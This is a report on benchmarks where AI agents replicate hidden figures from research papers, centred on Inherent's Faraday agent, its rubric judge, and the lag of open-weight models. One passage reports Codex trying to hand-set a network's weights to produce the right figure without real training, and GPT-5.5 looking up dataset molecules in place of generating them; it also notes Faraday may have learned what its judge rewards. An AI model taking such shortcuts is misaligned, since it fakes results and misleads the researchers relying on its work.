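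In 2024, strong models also had trouble with output format. In the benchmark's finance task, only 12% of the programs by Phi-3, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, ran, and 4% of its attempts produced output in the required format. GPT-4-turbo's programs ran 80% of the time, but more than half of those that ran produced output in the wrong format, so only 38% of its attempts got the format right.

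By 2025, the strongest models rarely made simple coding mistakes. In RECODE-H, these made up only 11% of GPT-5's errors, and most of the others contradicted the paper or came from gaps in knowledge.

SA-Bench is of limited help here. Hu and colleagues pool all four models when they sort the zero scores by cause, so their percentages don't separate the failures of GPT-4o, the weakest model, from those of Claude.

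### Replica: redrawing a figure the agent can't see

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Inherent used an open-weight model to direct a commercial one, a combination that none of the benchmarks in the table includes. They trained their agent, Faraday, on a new set of tasks called Replica.

In each task, the agent has to run an experiment from a published paper to reproduce one results figure that has been hidden from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found each plot of results and its caption, drew a box around the plot, and permanently removed it from the PDF. The team then checked every task by hand. The 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks are from machine-learning papers, and the 68 held-out test tasks are from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather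 forecasting.

The agent has the rest of the paper, internet access, one hour, and a seventh of an H200 graphics processor. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power than that, so the agent's task is to produce the most faithful smaller version. A good attempt may use a smaller network than the paper's.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task. It doesn't see the hidden figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claims instead of details such as the range of an axis. The rubric covers five things:

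- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The judge is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to compare the figure with the original, read the code and the agent's log, and optionally rerun the code. It scores each item from 0 to 1, and the final score is the average, so implementation counts for only a fifth of the total.

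To check the judge, the team had experts rank six attempts at each of ten tasks, then measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two runs of the judge agreed on 83% of pairs (τ = 0.66). The judge and the experts agreed on about 60% (τ = 0.19), and two experts agreed with each other on 65%.

These figures may understate how well the rubric judge does on ordinary tasks, because the team chose tasks on which that judge disagreed with a simpler one that used the same prompt for every paper. When the two judges ranked a pair differently, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The rubric clearly makes the judge more consistent, but there is little evidence that it makes the judge more accurate.

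### How Inherent trained Faraday

Faraday starts from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The team trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model attempted each task eight times, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The team used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

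A single score for an hour of work provides little information about which turns helped. In the later stages, the judge therefore also weighted each turn of an attempt by how much it had contributed. For example, in an attempt with one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300, if the first gets a weight of 2, the second gets two thirds, so the weighted total is still 400 tokens. When the team switched these weights off late in training, the scores collapsed after about 50 training steps.

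Faraday can edit files and run commands itself, and can also call Codex to write code. For the first 382 of 659 training steps, Codex ran the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and each attempt lasted 30 minutes. After that, Codex ran GPT-5.5 and attempts lasted an hour, as they did in the final tests.

### Faraday's lead over Claude and GPT-5.5

On the held-out science tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5, each run in its own company's coding scaffold. Faraday outscored both on 60% of these tasks, compared with about a third expected if the three agents were equally good. On the machine-learning tasks, which Faraday had trained on, it outscored both on 73%.

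Falck and colleagues split the scores for the machine-learning tasks by rubric item. Faraday was ahead of Claude on the depth of its experiments, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the figure, but about level with it on faithfulness to the paper's method. Faraday's lead is therefore weak evidence that it would build a network from a paper's description better than Claude would.

Faraday also trained against the same judge that graded the final tests, so it may have learned what that judge rewards. Experts ranked Faraday's attempt first in 29 of 41 comparisons, but those comparisons covered only tasks where the judge had already scored it at least 0.2 above both rivals. Nobody has tested whether experts prefer its work on average.

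Some of the attempts that the team examined clearly departed from the paper's design. One paper describes a network that turns molecules into points in a space and can turn any point back into a molecule. GPT-5.5 simplified the network so much that it couldn't turn points back into molecules, so its program looked up molecules in the dataset instead. Faraday's version generated new ones. In another task, the paper trains a recurrent network to produce regular pulses. When training failed, Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand, which could have produced the right figure without showing that the network can learn. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. The team picked these cases from those where Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't show how often each agent makes such mistakes.

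### How much of the skill belongs to the open-weight model?

Much of Faraday's performance comes from Codex. The team trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B without access to Codex, and it scored lower than Faraday had at the same stage, despite having twice as long for each task. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. An early version of Faraday that had only worked with GPT-5.4 mini did better on the held-out tasks as soon as the team gave it GPT-5.5.

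Access to Codex wasn't enough by itself, though. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B with the same tools was the weakest agent in the comparison, behind GPT-5.5 working alone, so having an untrained model direct Codex apparently made Codex worse. The team also ran 24 rounds of automatic prompt optimization for GPT-5.5, which barely changed its score. Training must therefore have helped Faraday plan experiments and check Codex's work.

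Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, but Inherent doesn't appear to have released Faraday's own weights. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), the company's announcement, doesn't mention a release. In late August 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed no linked model. Even with the weights, a user would need OpenAI's service to run Faraday as the team tested it. Faraday's lead over Claude is therefore a result for a mixed system, and doesn't mean open-weight models have caught up.

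### How many months behind?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days, using a general index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available commercial model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

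The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Measuring the lag on each model's release date avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. These figures show no steady trend, much like the ratios in the first table.

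The research group Epoch AI similarly estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but the lags Raschka lists give little reason to expect that.

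All three estimates describe general ability or software work, not how well models implement papers. They also count only publicly available models. Commercial developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.
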